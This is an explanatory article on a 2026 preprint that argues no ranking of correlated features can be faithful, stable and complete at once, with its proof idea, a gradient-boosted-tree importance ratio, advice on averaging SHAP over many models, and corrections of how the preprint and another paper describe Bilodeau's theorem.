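In the 2026 preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the scores add up. The rankings concern each feature's importance over a whole dataset, not for one input.

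In the core of the proof, x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal throughout the data. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ then predict equally well, and training may produce either. x₁ ranks higher for the first model and x₂ for the second, so a ranking that is the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or place the two features level.

The difference in importance between the two features depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one after another, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured feature is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.8 the ratio is about 2.8. The derivation assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. They also checked their proofs by computer, which confirms the reasoning but not assumptions like this one.

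One study reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. To address this, it proposes training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP importances and reporting features as tied when the averages can't separate them.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits the use of these methods' maps to infer a model's behaviour. The preprint wrongly describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Sarpong and Commey make a similar mistake when they present it as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties.

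Caraker and colleagues' result is a reason not to read one model's ranking as a fact about the world. If one lender's model relies on income and another's relies on the ratio of debt to income, their maps should differ. Averaging over 25 models gives a more stable estimate of which features are useful for prediction, but an applicant who wants to know why a particular model turned them down needs that model's map.
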